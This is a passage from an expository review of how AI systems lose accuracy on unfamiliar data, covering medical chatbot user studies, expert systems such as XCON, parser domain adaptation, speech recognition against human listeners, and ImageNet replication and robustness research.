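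The first loss, from 95% to 69%, seems to come largely from what people typed. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message left out information the model needed, and the user supplied more later in only seven of those. A doctor would also have had trouble with these messages, but would have asked questions. These results fit the simulated conversations of Laban and colleagues, in which chatbots did worse when the instructions arrived in pieces. The second loss happened after the model had given a correct suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the right ones.

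Only the first loss is brittleness in the model, and the user is partly responsible even for that. One pair of conversations is closer to brittleness in the usual sense. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Laboratory tests would not have predicted how poorly people did when using the models. Bean and colleagues tested the models on medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. They also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants, and did poorly on different scenarios.

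Because participants were randomly assigned, the difference from the control group can't be due to the kind of person who chooses to use a chatbot. However, the participants were not ill, and they used models from 2024 that are now far behind the best. A newer model might ask better questions, but its users might not make better decisions. Even users with medical training may do worse than the model alone. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone.

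### Why companies gave up their expert systems

Gill's 1995 survey tested the common claim that expert systems failed in business because they were brittle. Gill telephoned the owners of systems listed in a catalogue of commercial applications compiled in 1987. By 1992, most of the systems had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third were thriving. The main causes of the losses were managerial: users did not accept the system, its developers left, the company's priorities changed, or nobody managed the move from development to maintenance. Failure to meet technical or economic goals did not explain the losses.

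This is the best evidence against the familiar story, but it doesn't entirely rule out brittleness as a cause. A program that occasionally gives an absurd answer may lose its users' trust, and one that only its developers can extend may fall out of use after they leave. Both would count as managerial causes in a survey.

Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, describe eight systems they had helped to build at Nokia from 1986 onwards, in enough detail to separate some of these causes. One configured telephone exchanges for years and fell out of use only when that line of business shrank. Another, for designing cables, never got beyond limited trial use, partly because its rules could not cover the range of cables that customers wanted, and users found it clumsy to correct its proposals by hand. A third, for radio circuits, had design rules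 that were fairly easy to prototype but very hard to keep up to date. Only the cable system clearly lacked knowledge it needed, and even there a better way of correcting its proposals might have saved it. The researchers chose these eight for their long service, so outright failures are probably under-represented.

XCON, the most celebrated commercial system, checked customers' orders for computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) and worked out how the parts should fit together. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) report in *Expert Systems* that it handled more than 97% of the orders for DEC's VAX-11 machines. Three earlier attempts had failed, at least partly because they used conventional programming. DEC nearly cancelled XCON three times because people expected an instant expert and the prototype kept making mistakes.

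XCON's prototype had about 750 rules in 1980. Expanding it to about 3,500 took more than 50 person-years. Roughly half of the added rules refined what the system already did, and the other half let it handle new types of computer or new parts of the job, such as laying out cables. In *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, Soloway et al. (1987) counted 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year, or some 60 a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, so DEC was rewriting it in a new language to make maintenance easier.

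XCON was brittle in McCarthy's first sense, since people had to extend it by hand whenever the products changed. Few customers would have noticed, because DEC's staff kept adding rules as new products arrived. DEC considered the benefits well worth the expense. An evaluation based only on completed orders would have missed the brittleness, because it would have left out the salaries DEC paid to keep the rules up to date.

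People who use a general-purpose chatbot at work have to find out for themselves which tasks it can do reliably. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) studied how well professionals manage this in an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced better work than those who did not. The researchers designed another task that GPT-4 would tend to get wrong. Most consultants without GPT-4 solved it, but those who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer. Because this was a single task chosen for the purpose, the result does not show how often consultants would encounter similar tasks in their ordinary work.

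## Parsers and speech recognisers tested outside their training material

In a hospital or a company, many things change at once, so it is hard to tell how much of a bad result comes from unfamiliar cases. Researchers could measure this more easily with language programs. They could train a program on one collection of text and test it on another, then train a second copy on that other collection and see how much of the lost performance returned. The Penn Treebank project had annotated both of the collections they used most, so a label meant the same thing in each, unlike the labels on X-rays from different hospitals.

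### How a parser learns from the Wall Street Journal

A parser divides a sentence into phrases and works out which phrase belongs inside which. The standard training material for English was 39,832 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, about 950,000 words, with a tree of phrases that annotators had drawn by hand for each sentence. Statistical parsers like the one the computer scientist Eugene Charniak built take both their grammar and their probabilities from these trees.

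In the simplest version, the parser counts how often each grammar rule occurs in the trees. The rule "verb phrase → verb + noun phrase", for example, gets a probability equal to its share of all the verb phrases. The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of its rules, and the parser returns the most probable tree it can find.

Plain rules like this one are too coarse. Klein and Manning, in *Accurate Unlexicalized Parsing*, point out that the subject of a sentence is 8.7 times more likely than an object to be just a pronoun, so a single probability for all noun phrases fits neither subjects nor objects. Collins (2003), in *Head-Driven Statistical Models for Natural Language Parsing*, makes the probabilities depend on particular words as well. The parser builds each phrase outwards from its main word, or head, with a learned probability for each step, including the choice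 of which word depends on which head.

This leaves many numbers to estimate from one newspaper. In *A Distributional Analysis of a Lexicalized Statistical Parsing Model*, Bikel counted 727,930 different contexts for such steps in a parser modelled on Collins's. More than half of these contexts occurred only once in the training sentences, so such a parser also needs its cruder counts.

To score a parser, researchers compare its phrases with the annotators'. Precision, *P*, is the share of the parser's phrases that are right, and recall, *R*, is the share of the annotators' phrases that the parser found. The F-measure combines them:

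*F* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Annotators would mark six phrases in "She ate the salad with a fork". A parser that attaches "with a fork" to "the salad" finds all six but adds a seventh, "the salad with a fork". Recall is 6/6, precision is 6/7, and *F* is 92.3%. This parse wrongly implies that the fork was in the salad, but the error lowers *F* by less than eight points. A fall of five or six points in *F* can therefore reflect many misread sentences.

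### Splitting a fall into its parts

Gildea (2001), in *Corpus Variation and Parser Performance*, trained a parser on the Journal and tested it on other Journal sentences and on the Brown corpus, a mixed collection of American English printed in 1961. The annotated part of Brown is mostly fiction, including romances, mysteries and science fiction. The F-measure was 86.4 on the Journal and 80.6 on Brown. When Gildea trained the parser on Brown instead, it scored 84.0 on Brown. The fall of 5.8 points then splits in two:

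86.4 − 80.6 = (86.4 − 84.0) + (84.0 − 80.6) = 2.4 + 3.4

The 2.4 points remain even when the training matches the test, so they cannot be brittleness. The 3.4 points come from the mismatch.

This control is not quite fair, because the Brown training set had about 21,800 sentences, little more than half as many as the Journal's. With as many sentences, the Brown-trained parser would presumably have scored above 84.0. Some of the 2.4 points would then have been added to the 3.4, which is therefore probably an underestimate.

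Researchers repeated the comparison with two other parsers. Roark and Bacchiani report one set of results in *Supervised and unsupervised PCFG adaptation to novel domains*. McClosky, Charniak and Johnson (2006) report the other, for a later version of Charniak's parser, in *Reranking and Self-Training for Parser Adaptation*.

| Parser | Journal to Journal | Journal to Brown | Brown to Brown | Left with matched training | Due to mismatch |
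|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gildea | 86.4 | 80.6 | 84.0 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Roark and Bacchiani | 87.0 | 81.1 | 84.7 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| McClosky and colleagues | 89.7 | 82.9 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 3.8 |

The best of these parsers scores 3.3 points higher than the first on the Journal. It also scores higher on text unlike its training material, but the gap between its two scores is at least as large as the first parser's.

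The loss is much larger in the other direction. Roark and Bacchiani's parser scored 75.7 on the Journal after training on Brown, 11.3 points below the same parser trained on the Journal. Even 2,000 Journal sentences produced a better parser of the Journal than nearly 20,000 from Brown, so the size of the training set does not explain the gap. The Brown-trained parser scored 84.7 on Brown, but the 9-point drop between its two scores understates the loss, because the Journal is easier than Brown for a parser trained on the same corpus it is tested on.

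### The statistics that did not carry over

Gildea also removed one kind of statistic from the parser, the probability that a particular word depends on a particular head, such as "fork" on "with". According to Klein and Manning, this lowered the parser's score by at most half a point on Journal text and not at all on Brown. These word-pair statistics can therefore account for only about half a point of the 5.8-point fall, so most of it must have other causes.

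Gildea's explanation was that most word pairs are too rare to learn. Klein and Manning give the example of "stocks", a central topic of the Journal. In a million words of its text, "stocks stabilized" occurs once and "stocks skyrocketed" never occurs. Bikel later found that rarity cannot be the full explanation. When building its preferred tree, the parser had a word-pair statistic available 28.8% of the time, but the probabilities hardly differed from the cruder ones that ignored the head. On this account, even the pairs the parser has seen contribute little because they are uninformative.

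In either case the parser still produces an answer. A hand-written grammar that lacks the rule for a sentence may return no analysis at all, whereas a statistical parser may return what Klein and Manning called "a possibly very weird parse". Learning from data thus replaced outright failure with a decline that researchers could measure. The parser that McClosky and colleagues used scored 89.7 on the Journal, 82.9 on Brown and 74.0 on transcripts of telephone conversations. This decline looks much more gradual than abrupt, although nobody in that study trained a parser on conversations for comparison, and false starts and broken sentences may be hard for any parser. When a grammar returns no analysis, the user knows that something is missing, but the user may not notice a weird parse because it has the same form as a good one.

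### Who did what to whom

The loss is greater in semantic role labelling, which is closer to meaning. The task is to find the phrases that go with each verb and name their roles, for example who ate and what they ate. Pradhan, Ward and Martin (2007), in *Towards Robust Semantic Role Labeling*, report that systems trained on the Journal lost about 10 points of F-measure on other text. To their surprise, the loss was nearly the same whether that text was a different newswire or the Brown corpus.

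These systems apparently worked well on text close to the *Wall Street Journal* of 1989, the year of all the training articles, rather than on news in general. Someone choosing where to use such a system could not easily have guessed this from the subject matter, which would suggest that other news is closer to the Journal than romances are. However, Pradhan and colleagues give no matched-training score for the other newswire, so part of its 10-point drop may be due to the ordinary difficulty of the text.

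They did run the control for Brown, and they used the same amount of training material from each source, about 14,000 verbs, to avoid the flaw in Gildea's control. They also supplied correct parse trees so that parsing errors could not affect the result.

| Task | Journal to Journal | Brown to Brown | Journal to Brown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the phrases (F-measure) | 95.3 | 95.2 | 92.7 |
| Naming their roles (accuracy) | 86.1 | 80.1 | 72.0 |

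Finding the phrases carried over fairly well, but the score for naming their roles fell by 14.1 points. Of that drop, 6.0 points remained with matched training and 8.1 came from the mismatch. The system relied mainly on the path through the tree from the verb to the phrase to find phrases, and on the verb and the phrase's head word to name roles. Sentence structure is much the same in a newspaper and a novel, but verbs and nouns appear alongside different words and with different senses.

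Differences in verb sense seem to be a small part of the problem. When Pradhan and colleagues told the system the correct sense of every verb, its score on Brown rose only from 69.1 to 69.9, and its score on the very ambiguous verb "go" rose from 46.9 to 48.9. They suggest replacing proper names with general types, so that the system has to learn more general patterns. They expect this to lower its score on the Journal, so developers who looked only at that standard test would have rejected the change.

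Labelled examples of the new kind of text helped far more. Giving the Journal-trained system 5,625 examples from Brown's general fiction raised its score on that fiction from 70.1 to 78.1. A system trained on Brown and then given the same examples reached 78.7. But annotators have to label such examples by hand for every new kind of text, much as DEC's staff had to keep adding rules to XCON.

### Self-training: a parser that learns from its own output

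McClosky and colleagues tried to improve a parser's performance on Brown without using any labelled Brown sentences. They started with a two-stage system trained only on the Journal. The first stage produces its 50 best trees for each sentence, and the second stage, the reranker, reorders them using more detailed features, over a million in all.

They ran this system on unannotated articles from the *Los Angeles Times* and kept the top-ranked tree for each sentence. They then added 2.5 million of these machine-made trees to the Journal's hand-made ones, treating both as equally correct, and retrained the first stage on the whole collection.

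On Brown, the original first stage alone scored 82.9. The reranker raised this to 85.2, and self-training raised it to 87.8. A two-stage system trained entirely on Brown scored 88.4, so with the reranker, the mismatch lowered the score by 3.2 points before self-training and 0.6 points after it.

It is surprising that a parser improves by training on its own output, mistakes included, and more surprising that newspaper articles help it parse fiction. McClosky and colleagues think the extra trees fill gaps in the Journal's statistics. The parser may get most of an easy sentence right from structure alone and so learn how an unfamiliar word is used, which helps when the word appears in a harder sentence. This is a guess, and one of their own results doesn't fit it well. When they self-trained the parser on sentences from Brown itself, the first stage improved but the full system got slightly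 worse, falling from 86.6 to 86.1 on a development set, and they could not explain why.

The reranker and self-training together helped less on the telephone conversations, where the parser had made more errors to begin with. They raised the score from 74.0 to 77.0, removing about 12% of the errors, compared with 28% on Brown. McClosky and colleagues suggest self-training on intermediate material, such as a biology textbook for a parser intended for medical papers, but they call the idea highly speculative.

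### Feature duplication: one shared copy and one private copy

If some labelled examples of the new text exist, pooling them with the old ones may give them little influence, because the old examples may outnumber them by a hundred to one. Daumé (2007), in *Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, proposed a remedy that takes ten lines of code.

Suppose a program must label each word with its part of speech, and that it has learned from the Journal and from a few reviews of computer hardware. In the Journal, "monitor" is usually a verb. In the reviews it is usually a noun. An ordinary program has one feature for this word, "the word is *monitor*", and has to settle on a single compromise weight for "noun" and another for "verb". Daumé replaces the feature with three copies, one that is active in all text, one only in the Journal and one only in the reviews. In symbols, a list of features *x*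 becomes

Journal: (*x*, *x*, 0)  reviews: (*x*, 0, *x*)

The program can now give "noun" the weights (0, 0, 1) for the shared, Journal and review copies, and "verb" the weights (0, 1, 0). In a review, the shared and review copies are active, so "noun" scores 0 + 1 = 1 and "verb" scores 0 + 0 = 0. In the Journal, the scores are reversed. For a word like "the", which is a determiner everywhere, "determiner" can have the weights (1, 0, 0), so what the program learns applies to both kinds of text.

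Nobody has to specify which words are used differently, because the ordinary learning algorithm divides the weight between the copies. If a word occurs only in the Journal examples, its weight is split equally between the shared copy and the Journal copy, and only the shared half applies in a review. The program therefore still uses what it learned from the Journal, but gives it less weight, and a few examples from reviews can override it. *Domain Adaptation for Neural Networks by Parameter Augmentation* (2016) applies the same idea to neural networks, describing each weight as a shared part plus a part for one kind of text.

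Daumé's clearest success was in labelling parts of speech in medical abstracts. The training data contained 950,028 words of Journal text and only 11,264 words of abstracts.

| Training method | Words labelled wrongly in medical abstracts |
|---|---|
| Journal only | 12.02% |
| Both, simply pooled | 5.43% |
| Medical abstracts only | 4.15% |
| Both, with duplicated features | 3.61% |

Pooling gave worse results than leaving out the Journal. With duplication, including the Journal improved results, though most of the gain over the Journal-only program came from having some medical text.

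Duplication failed on a different task, dividing sentences into simple phrases, when Daumé treated each of eight sections of Brown as a separate kind of text. For science fiction, pooling gave an error rate of 3.14% and duplication 4.89%. In all eight sections, a program trained only on the other material made fewer errors than one trained only on the section itself. Developers can run this simple comparison before they use duplication. Daumé infers that the texts were too similar for separate copies to be worthwhile. Duplication also requires each text to be labelled by kind. For a third kind, absent from the training material, the program can use only the shared copies.

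### Speech recognisers against human listeners

These parsing experiments did not compare the parsers with people. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) made that comparison for speech by bringing together separate studies of six collections of recordings. The vocabularies ranged from ten words to more than 65,000, and the machines had not been trained on the speakers' voices. For each collection, Lippmann took the lowest published error rate for a machine and the lowest for people.

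| Material | Best machine | People |
|---|---|---|
| Strings of digits | 0.72% | 0.009% |
| Letters of the alphabet | 5% | 1.6% |
| Sentences for querying a naval database | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| Sentences from business news, close microphone | 6.6% | about 0.4% |
| Telephone conversations | 43% | 4% |
| Keywords missed in telephone conversations | 31.1% | 7.4% |

The middle column combines results from different machines, whereas the right-hand column describes one kind of listener. No recogniser had been run on all six tests, and the best on each was a system that its developers had tuned for that material by limiting its vocabulary and grammar to what the test contained and training it under similar conditions. Lippmann warns that this makes the machines look better than they are, because recognisers built for one collection generally do worse on the others. A single machine run on all six tests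 would have done worse than the column shows, perhaps much worse.

The human figures also have problems, which Lippmann acknowledges. Listeners could often replay a recording. Some experimenters corrected listeners' spelling or took a majority vote among three people, and each step sometimes halved the error rate. The famous 0.009% comes from three listeners who heard only the 70 strings that earlier listeners had got wrong when the audio was degraded. It amounts to two or three mistakes per listener in more than 25,000 strings. The naval figure comes from one person, and the 4% for conversations is an estimate of transcribers' errors that a colleague gave Lippmann. On the keyword task, people could not have scored below 7.2% because they only checked clips that a machine had already picked out.

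Most of these flaws favour the human listeners, but they are too small to explain the gap. Even without combining their answers by vote, individual listeners made about a seventh as many errors on the degraded digits as the machine made on clean ones.

Noise raised the machines' error rates far more than people's. In one test, researchers added the noise of a car at 60 miles an hour to sentences from the Journal. People's error rate stayed near 1%. At the loudest level, the machine's reached 12.8% with an algorithm that had sampled the noise beforehand and adjusted for it, and exceeded 40% without the adjustment. In another study, recognisers got about 2% of spoken digits wrong in quiet. When the noise was as strong as the speech, they got almost all of them wrong without adaptation and 40% wrong with the best adaptation available, while people stayed below 1%. This is the closest any of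 these experiments came to a sudden collapse in performance, and it occurred in systems that had learned from data.

A change of microphone caused a similar loss of accuracy. The machine's error rate rose from 6.6% to about 24% when a good close-talking microphone was replaced with a cheap one further from the speaker, while the human rate rose from about 0.4% to 0.8%.

Mitch Weintraub had people hold a spontaneous telephone conversation and later read a transcript of it aloud. The recogniser got 52.6% of the words wrong in the conversation and 28.8% in the reading. The words were the same, so the manner of speaking accounts for the difference. The 43% in the table is only partly a transfer loss, because developers had been tuning recognisers on these conversations for years. Part of it is the difficulty that remains after the right training, like Gildea's 2.4 points.

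The gap between machine and human error rates grows from under 1 percentage point on digits to 39 on conversations, but the ratio between them shrinks from 80 to about 11. In the microphone test, the gap widened by both measures, and the machine went from making about 16 times as many errors as people with the good microphone to 30 times as many with the cheap one.

Lenat and Feigenbaum held that people fail gently because they can fall back on general knowledge. Lippmann's evidence suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Listeners got 2% of the key words wrong in nonsense sentences such as "The cuff golf told the hold dive", where they could not use the meaning to guess. On a comparable task, a leading recogniser got 17% wrong without information about which words tend to follow which, and 3.6% wrong with it. People hear the sounds better, and they also adjust quickly to new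 voices. In a Japanese experiment, listeners needed only three syllables to do so.

These mid-1990s recognisers, which long predate systems such as Whisper, also gave little warning when an input was outside their range. Few could tell an unknown word from a known one, and Lippmann reports that many could turn ordinary background noises into well-formed sentences.

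## Image classifiers tested on newly collected pictures

The parsing and speech researchers measured drops in performance between collections that differed in subject, style or sound. Image classification researchers also tested a much smaller change. They built a second test set by the same procedure as the first, so a reliable classifier should score about the same on both.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

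ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, such as "goldfish" and "throne". By 2019, researchers had been tuning their networks against the same 50,000 test pictures for almost a decade, so the networks' scores might have been specific to those pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new pictures to find out (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019).

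Recht and colleagues followed the original procedure as closely as they could. They searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for pictures from a similar period, then paid online workers to look through grids of 48 candidates and pick those that showed, say, a goldfish. The share of workers who pick a picture is its selection frequency. The researchers put some of the old test pictures into the same grids and measured their selection frequencies too. For each category, they then sampled ten new pictures whose selection frequencies were distributed like those of the old ones.

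Finally, they ran existing classifiers on the new pictures.

| Classifier | Original test | New test | Rank on original test | Rank on new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (an older method, not a deep network) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

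Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 points on the new pictures, but the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed, unlike in the earlier worked example, where systems A and B switched places. A classifier chosen for its high score on the old pictures would also have been among the best on the new ones.

Chance can't explain the fall, because with 10,000 pictures it moves a score by only about a point. Too much tuning against the old test is also an unlikely cause. It should have hurt the newest classifiers most, since their developers had the most earlier results to build on, but they lost slightly less than the others. The scores lie close to a straight line:

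new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Recht and colleagues concede that a kind of over-tuning that cost every classifier the same amount would not show up in this comparison.

Recht and colleagues suspected that the choice of pictures had lowered the scores, and made two more test sets from the same Flickr pool to check. In the main set, an average of 73% of the workers shown a picture had selected it as matching its label, and classifiers scored 11.8 points lower than on the original test. They scored 3.2 points lower on a set where that average was 85%, and 2.1 points higher on one where it was 93%. All the pictures in the three sets were correctly labelled. The choice of pictures alone moved the average score by about 14 points, a range that covers almost all the networks developed since AlexNet.

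### The error in matching the pictures

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in how Recht and colleagues had matched the new pictures to the old ones. Each picture's selection frequency came from only about ten workers, so it was partly due to chance.

Engstrom and colleagues use coins to explain the problem. Suppose one pile contains rigged coins that always land heads, and another contains fair ones. Somebody flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads every time, as about one in 1,024 will. Their record matches that of the rigged coins, but only about half of them will land heads on the next flip. Most high scores among ImageNet's old pictures were accurate because those pictures had already passed a strict selection. Luck explained more of the high scores in the Flickr pool, which had not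 been through one.

In a simplified model, Engstrom and colleagues show that the new test set becomes a mixture of two kinds of picture. With *n* workers per picture, and a typical spread of quality in the pool, the shares are

*n* / (*n* + 4) like ImageNet's, and 4 / (*n* + 4) like the unfiltered pool's

With ten workers, 29% of the new pictures would resemble the unfiltered pool. With 40, the figure would be 9%.

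Engstrom and colleagues then showed each old and new picture to 40 workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas Recht and colleagues had found a slightly higher frequency for the new ones. After correcting for the difference, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point fall remained, give or take 1.5. The selection error therefore accounts for about 8 points, or roughly 70% of the fall. After the correction, the newest classifiers' slight advantage was also within the margin of error.

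This correction explains how the new pictures differed, but it doesn't improve any classifier's accuracy on them. Whether the fall in accuracy counts as brittleness depends on whether people also find the new pictures harder, and the evidence on that is mixed. Workers picked the new pictures less often, but *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people labelled both sets about equally well. Recht and colleagues found the same with CIFAR-10, a test of small pictures in ten categories that they had also rebuilt. Most likely, slightly less clear pictures lower classifiers' accuracy by several points and people's by very little, which is a real weakness in the classifiers but too small to call a knowledge cliff.

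### Odd positions, new hospitals and new cameras

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) tested classifiers on photographs of everyday objects with the background, rotation and viewpoint chosen at random, so a chair might appear tipped over and seen from above. This removes the usual link between an object and its surroundings, which a classifier can use as a shortcut. Classifiers performed 40–45% worse on *ObjectNet* than on other tests.

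Some of this drop may have causes other than odd positions. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) argues that networks trained on pictures of single objects were tested on whole scenes in ObjectNet, and that this difference alone might explain the drop. Taori and colleagues note that Borji, in an earlier reanalysis, questioned some of the labels but still found a substantial drop after allowing for them. ObjectNet also consists entirely of randomised pictures, whereas a classifier in ordinary use would be given fewer pictures of objects in unusual positions, such as chairs on their backs.

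Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, took their shifts from real applications instead. WILDS has ten datasets, some of them text or molecules. These four consist of pictures:

| Task | What changes | Measure | Familiar | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Naming animals in photographs from automatic cameras | Camera | F-measure, averaged over species | 47.0 | 31.0 |
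| Identifying land use from satellite images | Year, with the score taken from the worst region | Accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Finding heads of wheat in photographs of fields | Region | Accuracy | 63.3 | 49.6 |

The drops for land use and wheat are the most trustworthy because Koh and colleagues used a control much like Gildea's for parsers. They trained a second model on both old and new pictures and tested both models on the same new pictures, so harder pictures can't explain the difference between them. For the animals, they split the cameras at random, so the new locations should be no harder on average. The tumour figures compare slides from different hospitals, so harder-to-read slides could account for part of the 23-point drop.

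WILDS is weak evidence of how common large drops in performance are, because Koh and colleagues kept only datasets that showed them. They also list real shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including a change of location for a system that recognises objects in road scenes. It's hard to tell in advance when a new location will make a classifier perform worse.

### Effective robustness

Classifiers that do better on the old ImageNet pictures usually do better on the new ones as well, so a higher score on new pictures is not enough to show that a method has reduced brittleness. Taori and colleagues therefore measure effective robustness, ρ, by subtracting the score that ordinary accuracy would predict:

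ρ = accuracy on shifted data − β(accuracy on ordinary test)

Here β is the trend among classifiers with no special training for robustness, which the straight line fitted by Recht and colleagues can approximate. For ResNet-152, which scored 78.3% on the old pictures, the line predicts 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7% on the new ones. It scored 67.0%, so ρ, the difference, is only 0.3 points. A classifier that scored 80% on the old pictures and 75% on the new ones would be a real advance in robustness, because it would beat its predicted score of 68.6% by 6.4 points.

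Taori and colleagues looked for such an advance among 204 classifiers, 86 of which had features meant to make them robust, and found almost none on the rebuilt ImageNet test. EfficientNet-L2, one of the better cases, lost 7.5 points where the trend predicted 8.6, so its ρ was 1.1. The highest ρ they report among accurate classifiers was 2.1. The main exceptions had all been trained on far more pictures, but another network trained on 300 times the usual number showed no gain.

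Many of the 86 classifiers had been designed to withstand artificial damage such as noise and blur. Performance on pictures damaged this way was only weakly correlated (0.24) with effective robustness on the rebuilt test, so developers who relied on artificial damage could easily have overestimated their progress.

A classifier can also have a high ρ and still perform worse than others. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples (pictures altered slightly to fool a classifier) had an average ρ of 6.7 on video frames that people see as almost identical. But they were 8.5 points less accurate on the hardest frames than comparable networks without this training, because they were less accurate to begin with.

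Taori and colleagues also tested classifiers on ImageNet-A, a set of pictures that one network, ResNet-50, had misclassified. Classifiers weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance. Among stronger ones, each extra percentage point of accuracy on the ordinary test came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. A test made from one system's mistakes can therefore make systems of similar ability seem to fail abruptly, while slightly better ones score much higher. Wu and colleagues selected their impossible requests in a similar way, so the same caution applies to those.

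### Methods designed for unfamiliar data

Some training methods designed for new settings use examples from several sources, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and aim to learn only what the sources have in common. CORAL pushes a network to produce features with the same averages and correlations for every source. Invariant risk minimisation is meant to find features that make the same final classifier the best choice for every source. Ordinary training pools all the examples and reduces the average error.

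Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight methods meant to help classifiers handle pictures from new sources. For each of seven collections of pictures, they left out one source at a time, trained on the rest, and tested on the one left out. They gave every method the same number of attempts at finding good settings and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the sources it had not seen. CORAL, the best of the eight, averaged 67.2%, and invariant risk minimisation averaged 66.0%.

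Earlier papers had reported larger gains, but mostly over weaker versions of ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a bigger network, randomly cropped and recoloured the training pictures, and tuned the settings carefully, and ordinary training then beat the best published results on four collections. They leave open the possibility that the special methods can help. When they chose the settings using results on the unseen source, which a developer could not normally do, invariant risk minimisation scored 70.2% on artificially coloured digits and ordinary training scored 58.5%. The method can evidently help in a case built to suit it, if the developer already knows what the new pictures look like.

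Koh and colleagues got similar results on real shifts. On images from the new hospital, ordinary training scored 70.3%, and the three special methods scored between 59.5% and 68.4%. On images from the new cameras, CORAL scored about two points higher than ordinary training, and invariant risk minimisation scored 16 points lower.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) showed in *Accuracy on the Line* that the straight line Recht and colleagues found is common. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a line, which accounted for 99.6% of the variation on the rebuilt ImageNet test and 98.4% on the satellite images. Deep networks lay on the same line as much older methods. More training or more pictures of the same kind only moved a model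 along the line.

Recht and colleagues had suggested a simple way for such a line to arise. Suppose that each picture has a difficulty, that difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that each classifier has a skill *s*. If the chance of a right answer depends on skill minus difficulty, then

accuracy = Φ[(*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1)]

Here Φ converts any number into a probability, with Φ(0) = 50% and Φ(1) = 84%. If a new test has harder pictures but the same spread of difficulty, the number in the square brackets drops by the same amount for every classifier.

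ResNet-152's accuracies of 78.3% on the original pictures and 67.0% on the new ones correspond to 0.78 and 0.44 on the model's scale, so that drop is 0.34. Subtracting 0.34 from AlexNet's number predicts 43% on the new pictures, and it scored 44.0%. For PNASNet, the prediction is 73% and the score was 72.2%. The same drop therefore predicts both scores to within about one percentage point, even though the classifiers were developed years apart. Recht and colleagues offer the model only as an illustration, but these results are consistent with the new pictures being somewhat harder for every classifier.

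Where this regularity holds, an ordinary test predicts how far accuracy will fall, but it does not always hold. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to the CIFAR-10 pictures, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation in accuracy. The figure rose to 93% when the noise had the same statistical pattern as the pictures.

The tumour slides in WILDS are a more serious exception. Models that scored 95% on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. Since some models lost no accuracy, the new slides can't have been much harder in themselves, and most of the drop must come from what the other models had learned. A developer who tested only on slides from the familiar hospitals could not have told which models would fail at the new one.

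Higher accuracy on familiar data can go with lower accuracy on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that this can happen when training data contain wrong labels and irrelevant features, and a model memorises the wrong labels. The chest X-ray networks of Zech and colleagues showed a similar pattern, though they also differed from one another in their training data.

### Underspecification

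Models can behave differently on shifted data even when they were trained in the same way. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on familiar data but behave differently elsewhere. For example, a classifier may be able to recognise the cows in its training data by their outline, their hide or a mixture of the two, and chance during training determines which it uses.

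Underspecification is a different problem from a shortcut that improves accuracy on the training data. If grass helps identify cows in that data, training pushes every copy of the network to use it, and all the copies should fail in much the same way. With underspecification, the copies fail differently, and at least one of them may be fine.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number used to generate the random choices in training, such as the starting weights.

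| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Heavily pixelated pictures | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

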